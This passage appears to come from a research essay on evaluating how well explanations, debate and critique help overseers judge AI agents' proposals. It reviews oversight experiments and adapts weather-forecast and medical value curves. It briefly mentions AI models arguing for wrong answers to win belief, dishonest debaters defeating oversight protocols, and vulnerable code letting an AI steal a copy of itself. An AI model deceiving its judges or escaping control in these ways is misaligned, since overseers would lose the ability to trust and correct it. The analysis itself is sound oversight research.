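In two of the experiments that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, people judged a text, so an ideal reader would have needed no explanation. In the first, participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The table shows the rise in accuracy for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on the ten words that weighed most in the AI's prediction | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
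| Two similar reviews, one from each of the AI's categories | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Highlights on ten random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random highlights contain no information about the review, yet they account for most of the improvement. On these figures, the content of the real highlights added about 0.03 and the content of the similar reviews about 0.01. If the groups were about equally large, the margin of error on such a difference would also be around 0.03, so the experiment can't establish that real highlights help more than random ones.

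Guo and colleagues put the information in people's unaided decisions at about 0.1 above the prior, which they say is about a fifth of what an ideal reader could extract. The ideal reader's gain would then be roughly 0.5, and the real highlights produced about a fifth of it. They produced about a quarter of the roughly 0.4 that the unaided decisions left unused. This quarter equals the share only if participants acted on what they knew as well as an ideal decision-maker would have. The estimate of 0.5 may also be too high, because it is the largest gain possible with two answers and implies that an ideal reader could spot nearly every fake review from its text. If the reviews reveal less than that, the highlights recovered a larger fraction.

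In the second experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and the comparison group saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. Four types of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between 0.00 and 0.01 for books and between −0.02 and 0.00 for beers. Explaining the case for both possible answers had the worst result, lowering accuracy on the beer reviews by 0.02 (interval −0.03 to −0.01).

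Guo and colleagues argue that their benchmarks would have predicted this before anyone ran the study. Some explanations contained information about the reviews. On the book reviews, the explanation of the AI's preferred answer held about half of what an ideal reader could get from the full text. But people's unaided decisions already reflected that information, so an ideal decision-maker who had those decisions would gain almost nothing from the explanation.

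The prediction is uncertain because the random highlights also gave an ideal decision-maker no benefit, yet people gained 7 points from them. A better sign of whether an explanation can help may be how much of the available information people fail to use without one, which was a lot for the fake reviews. Two experiments, analysed after their results were known, are weak evidence for a general rule.

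The chest-radiograph example calculates the largest possible gain but does not test participants. The decision is whether to take a biopsy, and blood tests establish whether the patient has a heart problem. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while no biopsy scores 0.5. An ideal reader of the radiographs would score about 0.12 higher than someone who knows only how common the disease is, an improvement of roughly 25%. The gain over the doctors' own judgements is also about 0.12, which suggests that those judgements contained almost no useful information for this choice.

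However, the researchers inferred the radiologists' choices by applying fixed rules to their written reports, rather than asking them to choose, so the 0.12 includes whatever those rules discarded. Guo, Wu and colleagues used radiographs from the same collection, with the full reports and a payoff for stated probabilities. They found that the reports and the predictions of five AI models each contained information that the other lacked. None of the four explanations in the first analysis added much to the inferred decisions on its own, and no one has tested whether they would help a radiologist.

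### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

Guo, Wu and colleagues also tested ILIV-SHAP, their variant of SHAP that accounts for the person's own judgement. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise each guess after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the features so that the AI could use them but people could not interpret them. The error in the table is the average gap between guess and price, as a percentage of the price.

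| What participants saw with the prediction | Fall in error, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| Ordinary SHAP scores | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP scores, with the ILIV-SHAP inputs highlighted | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

Most of the fall in error came from the prediction. Ordinary SHAP scores added nothing, and the highlights added about one point. The experiment had no condition with random highlights, which matters given the hotel-review result. But the researchers also tested a second AI, which was about equally accurate and used only the four features people understood. With that AI, error fell by 5.31 points with the highlights and by an average of 5.96 points across all three conditions, so the highlights did worse than the average of the other two. Highlighting in itself therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain.

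We can't calculate a share from these results. The paper estimates that an ideal decision-maker who had people's first guesses would cut the error by another 4.61 points with the first AI's predictions. People cut it by 5.96 points with the predictions alone, or 129% of the ideal decision-maker's gain. But the ideal decision-maker has probably already corrected habitual mistakes in the first guesses, such as guessing too high, while the participants' gain includes correcting them. The 129% mixes two baselines, like the 143% for the overseer who approved everything. The authors call the experiment a proof of concept because they built in the AI's advantage by disguising the features.

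The same paper has the published figures closest to such a share, although they concern an AI's predictions rather than its explanations. Guo, Wu and colleagues used data from a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from each set of decisions, as a fraction of the gain from using people's decisions, the AI's predictions and seven features of the videos, such as a flickering face, all together. People's unaided decisions provided about 15% of that value, the AI's predictions about 65%, and the decisions people made after seeing those predictions about 30%.

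People who saw the AI's predictions recovered a share of (30 − 15)/(100 − 15), or about 0.18, of the gap to full information. With the AI's predictions as the target, the share is (30 − 15)/(65 − 15), or 0.30. These calculations use the information in people's decisions, not the payoffs they earned. Even so, the decisions were less than half as informative as the AI's predictions.

An audit of a language model shows a similar shortfall. Guo and colleagues trained two models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless ones. A third model, Qwen3-14B, played the overseer and had to judge, for each prompt and reply, whether the reply came from the toxic model. The explanations listed one to five features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into patterns, each with a description in words. Three features were enough for an ideal reader to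 gain all but about 4% of the theoretic value, but Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five (interval 0.03 to 0.05).

Almost none of the loss comes from information missing from the explanation. The last two features add almost nothing for an ideal reader, yet they doubled the simulated overseer's gain, perhaps because they repeat the evidence in a form that is easier to use. Guo and colleagues take the remaining gap as a reason to train overseers, but part of it may come from the experiment itself. Under the instructions printed in the paper, the overseer had to answer in one word whether the model was "toxic/harmful", without being told how common toxic models are. A human auditor with a clear description of the problem and time to think might do much better, or might read the features less carefully.

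### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Some debate experiments measure all three values needed to calculate the share. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges and a strong model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the debater or consultant. In three reading tasks, the strong model could quote from an article that the judge did not have. The judges answered on their own, with the help of a debate or a consultant, or with the article itself. Khan and colleagues ran the same comparison on a single reading task earlier that year.

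All four judges did best with the article. Three did better after a debate than after a consultancy or without help, so debate recovered a share between 0 and 1 for them. For the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, debate was no better than no help, so the share was about zero. More rounds of debate made no significant difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step tended to make them worse or change nothing.

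The results were much weaker on questions that came without an article, such as maths, logic and science problems. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so it is a poor model of an overseer who knows less than they do. For the other two judges, the paper concludes that debate brings a small benefit or none. Much of debate's value on the reading tasks therefore seems to come from quotations that supplied facts the judge lacked.

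More recent work finds that a critic can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model attempt programming problems and visual puzzles while a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, the solver argued for its own answer. In the debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the solver. The critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. It made no significant difference in the other two.

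An ideal judge could work out the critic's arguments unaided, so by Proposition 1 the whole gain comes from helping a limited judge use the information it already has. Elasky and colleagues found a gain when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The score understates this benefit for an overseer who loses more from a harmful approval than from a needless refusal. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish these conditions as a rule. They also found that a single critique did about as well as a full debate, so using one would save an overseer reading time.

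A judge's accuracy can rise a lot without the judge getting better at judging. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models discuss a question, can change their minds, and look for the point on which their disagreement depends. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The setup concentrates on questions where the two models start with different answers and at least one is correct, so a judge who picked one of the two at random would be right about half the time, and standard debate apparently did no better.

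When the two models reach agreement, the judge mostly accepts their answer, and the paper derives a formula in which the judge's ability then matters little. The gain therefore comes from the strong models correcting each other, and the judge acts much like the overseer who always follows the AI. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and say that a dishonest model would undermine both their method and debate.

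### Human judges who know the AI is usually right

An overseer normally knows what the AI recommends before checking it, and expects the recommendation to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people under these conditions, giving each person four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the artificial language Lojban. The participants knew that the AI was right most of the time. When asked the questions directly, the AI had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

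Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the AI and 71% afterwards. With a correct answer valued at 1, the share is 0.16/0.45, or 0.36. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have given 75% accuracy and a share of 0.44. No separate group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the participants' improvement could come from the extra time.

Participants' accuracy of 71% combines very different results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. They gave the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's own answer was wrong, or 37.5%. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the other cases. If accepting an answer were like approving a proposal in the running example, the expected payoff would be 0.75 × 0.82 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.625 × 40, or about −0.1, which is no better than refusing everything. The 72 corrections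 also overstate how often people noticed errors themselves, because in 20 of them the AI switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. The paper predicts that such contradictions will become rarer as models improve.

Half the participants first read arguments from the AI for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different, but they were more often right when the AI was wrong. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when an AI chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, where judges heard only that AI, they were as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. Adding an opposing debater helped judges catch the wrong choices but made them slightly less accurate on the right ones. An explanation that includes the case against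 the agent's recommendation could therefore recover a larger share when wrong approvals do a lot of harm, and a smaller share when they do little.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw the AI's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The list's calculated share, measured from the group without it, is −0.04. For the questions the AI got wrong, specialists had found that each list included at least one point likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, though the other points were often less useful. Research also made people in both groups more confident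 in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

These results cast doubt on a more encouraging 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy improves results, but the gain shrinks as the model becomes able to answer everything the person can.

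Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a fact-checking study with a similar lesson, in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. They propose that a person should accept an AI's claim only after it passes enough small checks, each with a known chance of exposing an error. They have tested this only with a language model in the person's place. The answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models, but not for others.

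### Is the unaided judge a fair baseline?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that an unaided judge is a weak baseline. The reading experiments support this objection, since debate helped much more reliably when debaters could quote from an article hidden from the judge. For someone deciding whether to deploy an explanation, however, the missing facts it supplies are part of its value, so the unaided overseer is the right baseline if the overseer would otherwise decide without those facts. The objection matters more for the claim that arguing helps. Testing that claim would require another arm in which the judge sees the same quotations without the arguments.

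They would also need to know how well the judge would do by always accepting the AI's answer. This comparison requires no extra participants, and it makes the first Recchia experiment look like a failure instead of a clear success. If the judge recovers a smaller share than blind agreement would, the judge's scrutiny, as it stands, makes decisions worse overall.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the agent score difference, their alternative to judge accuracy, on school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The squared-error version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so its maximum is 2. The last column below is a calculated share. The paper reports the judge's expected score without help as −0.238, and a perfect judge would score 0.

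| Method | Agent score difference | Judge's expected score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.238 | 0 |
| One argument from an AI | 1.23 | −0.341 | −0.43 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.629 to −0.545 | −1.64 to −1.29 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.158 to −0.142 | 0.34 to 0.40 |

The single argument is the method most like an agent's explanation, and its share is negative. That share depends heavily on how often the AI argues for the wrong answer. The expected score assumes that an AI is more likely to argue for whichever side earns it more belief. With an agent score difference of 1.23, the formula has the AI argue for the truth only about 77% of the time, while one current model does so over 90% of the time. A more honest AI would raise the single argument's share, perhaps above zero, without changing the agent score difference.

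Measured by the agent score difference, a single argument is about as good as no help, because the AI gains as much from telling the truth as it would if the judge ignored its argument. The share also counts the damage done when the AI argues for the wrong answer. Neither measure is very informative about rare disasters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let an AI steal a copy of itself.

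### The average over many experiments

The broadest evidence on explanations is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) mentioned at the start, which found no significant gain from them. Recchia and colleagues say it covers 106 experiments, so the figure of 370 studies probably counts separate results within experiments.

An average gain near zero doesn't mean the share is near zero everywhere. The meta-analysis treats a null result the same whether there was nothing left to recover or a great deal that people failed to use. Better explanations could help only in the second case.

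The review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks rather than in creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but it beat both when the person was better. Oversight moves towards the first case as agents improve, and the participants who talked to an AI that was right 75% of the time also did worse than the AI alone. Among the studies from 2022 and 2023, the combinations were no longer significantly worse or better than the better of the two alone. The newest experiments in the review date from 2023, so few of them can have involved an agent explaining its own actions.

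## When the costs of the two kinds of error are not known

An experiment shows which proposals people approved, but not how much they lose from each kind of error, so the share depends on the payoffs assumed. The display that Hossain and colleagues tested had a share of 0.39 under one set of payoffs and 0.51 under another. Payoffs can also differ between overseers. A harmful change to a payment service may lose a hundred times what a good one gains, while a similar change to a test server loses almost nothing.

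In either case, the evaluator can calculate the share at every threshold and report a curve instead of one number. Weather forecasters and medical statisticians have drawn such curves for decades. They assume that users know what each outcome is worth to them and that only the evaluator lacks this information. This assumption does not hold for overseers who are unsure what the outcomes are worth to them.

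### Relative economic value

Forecasters use the cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century. A user, such as a council that grits roads, can pay C to protect against an event, such as ice, that would otherwise cause a loss of D. If the event has probability q, the average loss without protection is qD, so the user should protect whenever q is above C/D, the cost-loss ratio.

The running example has the same form, with refusing as the protection. Subtracting 10 from every payoff does not affect the share. Refusing then always loses 10, approving a harmful proposal loses 50 and approving a harmless one loses nothing. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 10/50, or 20%, the same threshold as before.

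Relative economic value compares a forecast with two reference points. The lower one is climatology, the expense of a user who knows only how often the event occurs and therefore always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. The upper one is a perfect forecast. Write o for the frequency of the event, H for the hit rate (the fraction of events that the forecast predicted) and F for the false alarm rate (the fraction of non-events for which it predicted one). The average expenses are

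climatology: min(C, oD)

perfect forecast: oC

actual forecast: C × (Ho + F(1 − o)) + D × (1 − H)o

and the relative economic value is

V = (climatology − actual forecast) / (climatology − perfect forecast)

V is 0 for a forecast that is no better than climatology and 1 for a perfect one. If we divide every expense by D, C and D matter only through their ratio, so a single curve of V against C/D covers all users. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, also allow for damage that no protection could prevent. This damage adds the same amount to all three expenses, so it cancels out of V.

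Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives a curve of value against cost-loss ratio for a real forecast. The forecast predicted, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day, and Richardson scored it over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics for the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from the five-day forecast.

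Richardson also lists ratios that other researchers estimated for actual decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. All of them are below 0.2. A user with any of these ratios would have gained nothing from that rain forecast, even though its best score was 40%.

### The curve for the running example

If refusing a proposal is treated as the protective action, relative economic value equals the share when the baseline is an ideal overseer who knows only the prior. Throughout the table, the overseer with the explanation approves 80% of harmless proposals and 5% of harmful ones, and only the loss from approving a harmful proposal changes. The last column instead uses the overseer's own unaided decisions as the baseline.

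| Loss from approving a harmful proposal | Threshold | Best payoff on the prior | Payoff with the explanation | Share, prior-only baseline | Share, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4.0 | 5.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 23.3 | 30% | 0 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 20% | 0 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0 | 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Against the prior-only baseline, the share peaks at 0.75, which is the approval rate for harmless proposals minus the approval rate for harmful ones, 0.80 − 0.05. To see why, write h for the first rate, m for the second and π for the rate of harm, and let

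r = πL / ((1 − π)G)

This is the total loss from approving every harmful proposal, relative to the total gain from approving every harmless one. When r is above 1, the best choice on the prior is to refuse everything, for a payoff of 0. The explanation then brings (1 − π)Gh − πLm out of a possible (1 − π)G, so

share = h − m × r

When r is below 1, the best choice on the prior is to approve everything. An overseer with the explanation gains πL(1 − m) by refusing harmful proposals and loses (1 − π)G(1 − h) by refusing harmless ones. Perfect information would gain πL, so

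share = (1 − m) − (1 − h) / r

The first expression falls as r rises above 1, and the second falls as r drops below 1. The peak is therefore at r = 1, where both equal h − m. At that point the threshold equals the rate of harm, so an overseer who knows only the prior is indifferent. Richardson gives the same result for forecasts as H − F, which is 0.95 − 0.20 here.

The curve reaches zero at thresholds of 2.6%, the share of approved proposals that are harmful, and 67%, the share of refused proposals that are harmful. Someone with a threshold below 2.6% would do better to refuse every proposal than to copy the overseer's decisions, because even the approved proposals are too likely to be harmful. Someone with a threshold above 67% would do better to approve every proposal, because even the refused ones are not likely enough to be harmful to justify refusing them.

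The share measured from the overseer's own baseline behaves differently because that baseline also changes with L. The explanation corrects half of the overseer's needless refusals (from 40% of harmless proposals to 20%) and five sixths of their harmful approvals (from 30% to 5%). The share is an average of these two fractions, each weighted by the unaided overseer's loss from that type of error, so it moves from 0.50 towards 0.83 as the loss from a harmful approval grows. An evaluator who knows nothing about the payoffs still knows that the share lies between these two values.

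The same method narrows down the result of Hossain and colleagues. Their display prevented 56% of the forbidden approvals, but the group using it refused 14.2% of legitimate requests instead of 8.3%, a correction of −71%. The share could therefore be anywhere from −0.71 to 0.56. It is positive if a forbidden approval loses more than about a fifth of what a legitimate one gains, and 0.39 or more if it loses at least as much. That covers most plausible payoffs, but only for an experiment in which half of the requests were forbidden. If 5% were, a forbidden approval would have to lose more than about 3.6 times what a legitimate one gains for the display to help.

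### Relative utility in medicine

Baker and colleagues proposed a similar curve, relative utility, for models that predict a person's risk of disease. It is the fraction of the utility of perfect prediction that the model attains at a given risk threshold. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives it in terms of sensitivity, the fraction of sick people whom the model puts above the threshold, and specificity, the fraction of healthy people whom it puts below. With t for the threshold and π for the prevalence of the disease,

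if t ≥ π: relative utility = sensitivity − t/(1 − t) × (1 − π)/π × (1 − specificity)

if t ≤ π: relative utility = specificity − (1 − t)/t × π/(1 − π) × (1 − sensitivity)

There are two formulas because a doctor without the model should treat no one when the threshold is above the prevalence and everyone when it is below. In the running example, the sensitivity is the share of harmful proposals refused, 0.95, and the specificity is the share of harmless proposals approved, 0.80. The formulas then give 0.48 at a threshold of 50% and 0.71 at 20%, as in the table. They assume that the prediction takes almost no time or money to get and use. If each explanation took time worth 0.5 units to read, the share would fall from 0.71 to 0.64 at a threshold of 20% and from 0.48 to 0.32 at 50%. The fall is larger at 50% because perfect information adds less there.

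Medical papers more often publish the numerator of this ratio, the net benefit. *Tailored Bayes* derives it as the expected utility of acting on the model minus that of treating no one. Doctors can use it to choose between models, but it does not show how much value remains to be gained. In *Prediction Model for Early-Stage Pancreatic Cancer Using Routinely Measured Blood Biomarkers*, using the model to decide on a biopsy had at least as much net benefit at every risk threshold as doing a biopsy on everyone, on no one, or on the basis of two standard blood markers. At a threshold of 30%, the prevalence among patients with suspected pancreatic cancer, using the model was equivalent to reducing the biopsy rate by 6% (95% interval 1% to 11%) without missing any early cancers.

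A perfect test would spare the 70% of patients who don't have cancer a biopsy. If the 6% is measured against doing a biopsy on everyone, as is usual, the relative utility is 6/70, or about 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The threshold equals the prevalence, so the relative utility curve should also peak here. The model is the best option available, but it recovers less than a tenth of the value of a perfect test.

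Other curves stop being positive well before the highest thresholds. In *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records*, the models that predicted dementia had no benefit over treating no one at thresholds above 20%, so they would not help a doctor who would act only on a higher risk than that.

### Overseers who decide at different thresholds

The table above assumes that the decisions stay the same whatever the payoffs. This is right when there is one overseer whose payoffs the evaluator doesn't know, because that overseer has already made the decisions. But overseers with different payoffs should make different decisions after reading the same explanation.

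In the earlier example of stated probabilities, the overseer sorted 1,000 proposals into three groups, in which 2.6%, 12.5% and 79.7% of the proposals were harmful. Someone with a threshold of 20% should approve the first two groups, which contain 90% of the harmless proposals and 8.3% of the harmful ones. Someone with a threshold of 9.1% should approve only the first.

| Threshold | Share if everyone approves only the first group | Share if each overseer applies their own threshold |
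|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 9.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The same thing happens with weather forecasts. An ensemble forecast runs the weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the fraction of runs in which it rains gives a probability. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) compared the European Centre's ensemble with its single high-resolution forecast, which gives only a yes or no, for summer rain over Europe four and six days ahead. The ensemble had more value at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast had no value at low or high ratios. An agent that reports a graded risk can likewise help more overseers than one that only recommends approval or refusal, if the risks are accurate.

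The grades have to be fine enough for the most cautious overseer. Zhu and colleagues found that their ensemble of 14 runs had negative value for users with very low cost-loss ratios. The ensemble could not show a risk smaller than the one implied by a single run predicting the event, so users who should have acted on smaller risks could not tell when to act. An overseer who needs to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000 has the same problem if an explanation's lowest grade is "low risk".

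The curve can be reduced to its average, but the result depends on assumptions about the users. The Brier skill score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is one such average. Richardson explains that it equals the overall value for a population of users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. It is the total that these users save divided by the total that perfect forecasts would save them. According to Zhu and colleagues, it also assumes that the same amount of property is at stake at each ratio. In the running example, the average is 0.26 if everyone makes the same decisions and 0.62 if each overseer applies their own threshold.

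An even spread of thresholds is rarely realistic, because it implies that half of overseers would approve a proposal that was more likely than not to be harmful. Richardson's example of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, shows how much this matters. The Brier skill score was 0.06, but the users who gained most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. We would therefore plot the curve and mark the thresholds that overseers are likely to have. If an average is necessary, it should give more weight to those thresholds.

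### What users actually attain

A curve drawn from probabilities assumes that every user picks the best threshold for their payoffs and knows how reliable the forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (Millner, 2009) drops the second assumption. In its model, users learn whether to rely on a forecast from how their past choices turned out, as in the psychological theory of reinforcement learning. This gives an adjustment factor that lowers the relative value users attain below the theoretical value, with the largest difference for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill.

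If overseers have seen a few explanations go wrong, they might rely on them for only 70% of proposals and make the best choice under the prior for the rest. Every point on the share curve then drops by 30%, so 0.71 becomes 0.50. The explanations are as good as before, but the overseers have not yet learned how far to trust them. Millner's result comes from a model of users, not observations of them, so it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

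Even a user who understands the forecast may choose the wrong threshold. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, notes that users set their threshold from past performance, so they will get less than the potential value if conditions change or if they had too few past cases to choose well. Regular updates to an agent create both problems, because each new version makes some of the overseer's experience with the old one obsolete.

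The share doesn't need Millner's correction when VE comes from real decisions, because any mistrust has already lowered VE. The correction matters when an evaluator collects probabilities from one group and calculates what overseers with other payoffs would gain, because without it the calculation gives an upper estimate.

### Ranking explanations without knowing the payoffs

An evaluator who only wants to choose between two explanations may not need to know the payoffs, because one explanation may be more informative in Blackwell's sense, meaning at least as useful in every decision problem. There are infinitely many such problems, but Guo and colleagues use a result by Hu and Wu that reduces the check to a single family, the V-shaped scoring rules.

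A V-shaped scoring rule has one parameter, μ, which is the threshold. Let s be 1 if the proposal is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. For μ up to 1/2, the scores are

refuse: 1/2 + (s − μ) / (2(1 − μ))

approve: 1/2 − (s − μ) / (2(1 − μ))

and for μ above 1/2 the two states swap roles. The name comes from the best expected score, which forms a V when plotted against the probability of harm, with its lowest point at μ. At μ = 0.2, approving a harmless proposal scores 0.625 and refusing it 0.375, while approving a harmful one scores 0 and refusing it 1. The differences are 0.25 and 1. Multiplied by 40, they are the running example's 10 and 40.

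These rules are enough because any decision about two states is a sum of problems with two actions. Suppose the overseer can also try a change on a small part of the system, which gains 4 if the change is harmless and loses 4 if it is harmful. They should approve fully below a 14.3% probability of harm, run the trial between 14.3% and 50%, and refuse above 50%. The best payoff at any probability is the sum of the best payoffs in two simpler problems. The first has a gain of 6, a loss of 36 and a threshold of 14.3%. The second has a gain of 4, a loss of 4 and a threshold of 50%. An explanation that is better for an ideal reader at both thresholds is also better in the problem with three actions.

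If one explanation gives an ideal reader at least as high a payoff as another at every μ, it is therefore at least as good for every decision about the same two states. This guarantee is useful because, as Guo, Wu and colleagues note, doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients, so no single payoff table describes their decisions.

Often neither explanation wins everywhere. The two explanations compared earlier under accuracy cross in this way. The first led the overseer to approve 80% of harmless and 5% of harmful proposals, and the second 95% and 30%. Their shares, measured from the prior-only baseline, are:

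| Threshold | Loss from approving a harmful proposal | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 41.7% | 14 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 9.1% | 100 | 0.59 | −0.34 |

No ranking holds for all overseers, but the evaluator only needs to know whether the overseers' loss is more or less than 1.4 times their gain, the ratio at which there is a tie. A company can usually tell, even if it can't put a number on either error.

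The value curves of real forecasts can cross too. Zhu and colleagues compared their ensemble with single forecasts of air pressure patterns in the spring of 1999. One day ahead, the single forecasts were more valuable for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the ensemble was more valuable for everyone else. From five days ahead, the ensemble was better for nearly all users. The comparison slightly favoured the single forecasts, because the researchers calibrated them on the data used for scoring but calibrated the ensemble on earlier data.

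When curves cross, an evaluator can choose by the worst case. Guo and colleagues define the robust value of an explanation as an ideal reader's smallest gain over the prior at any threshold μ from 0 to 1. But the smallest gain over that whole range is zero, even for perfect information. At a threshold of 0, refusing a harmless proposal loses nothing, so the reader can refuse everything and no information can help. The method is useful only if the evaluator can rule out some thresholds.

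Suppose the company is confident that its overseers' thresholds lie between 9.1% and 50%. Each share curve rises up to the rate of harm and falls after it, so its lowest point in any range is at one of the ends, and the evaluator only needs to calculate the share at 9.1% and 50%. The worst case is 0.48 for the first explanation and −0.34 for the second, so the evaluator would choose the first. This protects the most cautious overseers, but those with a threshold of 50% would do better with the second. An evaluator who knows that nearly all overseers have a threshold of 50% should weight the thresholds by how common they are instead of taking the minimum.

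The guarantee covers only ideal readers, who correct for any consistent exaggeration in the probabilities they see. Real overseers act on their own probabilities, so they can gain from an improvement that the ranking does not reflect. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous, practised with the predictions of an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged images without the AI. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw more extreme ones that matched the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only the predicted category.

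Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, so that their stated probabilities came closer to how often the cells were cancerous. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart did not clearly improve more than that of the other groups. If these participants just moved all their probabilities towards 50%, an ideal reader of their judgements would gain nothing, because that reader would have made the correction anyway. But an overseer with a threshold of 9.1% who estimates a 12% risk as 2% will approve a proposal they should refuse, and better calibration would prevent that. We should therefore also compare explanations by the decisions of real overseers, at each threshold that matters.

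## When overseers are unsure of their own values

The threshold curves leave out overseers who are unsure of their own payoffs. Someone deciding whether to approve the release of patient records for research may not have decided how much the patients' privacy counts against the research, and more detail about the records will not settle that. An explanation can then cover everything relevant about the proposal and still leave the overseer unsure what to do.

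### Learning the facts, one's values or both

We can include this uncertainty by letting the payoff u(a, s, w) depend on the value system w as well as on the action a and the state s. The overseer has a probability for each value system, just as they have one for each state. There are then three quantities to calculate. Two are partial EVPIs, for the facts alone and for the values alone, and the last is the EVPI for both together:

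facts: E over s of [max over a of E over w of u(a, s, w)] − V

values: E over w of [max over a of E over s of u(a, s, w)] − V

both: E over s and w of [max over a of u(a, s, w)] − V

where V is the expected payoff of the best choice made without learning anything.

Suppose an agent proposes releasing a dataset about a company's customers. It is 50% likely that outsiders could re-identify the customers, that is, work out who they are from the other details. The overseer thinks it 50% likely that they care strongly about privacy and 50% likely that their concern is weak, and neither question bears on the other. Refusing pays 0, and approving pays these invented amounts:

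| | Weak concern | Strong concern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-identification impossible | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Re-identification possible | 2 | −12 | −5 |

An ideal overseer who can't find out which value system is theirs needs only the last column, because an action's expected payoff depends only on the average. They approve if the probability of re-identification is below 6/11, or about 55%. It is 50%, so they approve, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

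| What the overseer learns | When they approve | Expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | always | 0.5 | |
| The facts | if re-identification is impossible | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Their values | if their concern is weak | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both | unless re-identification is possible and their concern is strong | 3.5 | 3.0 |

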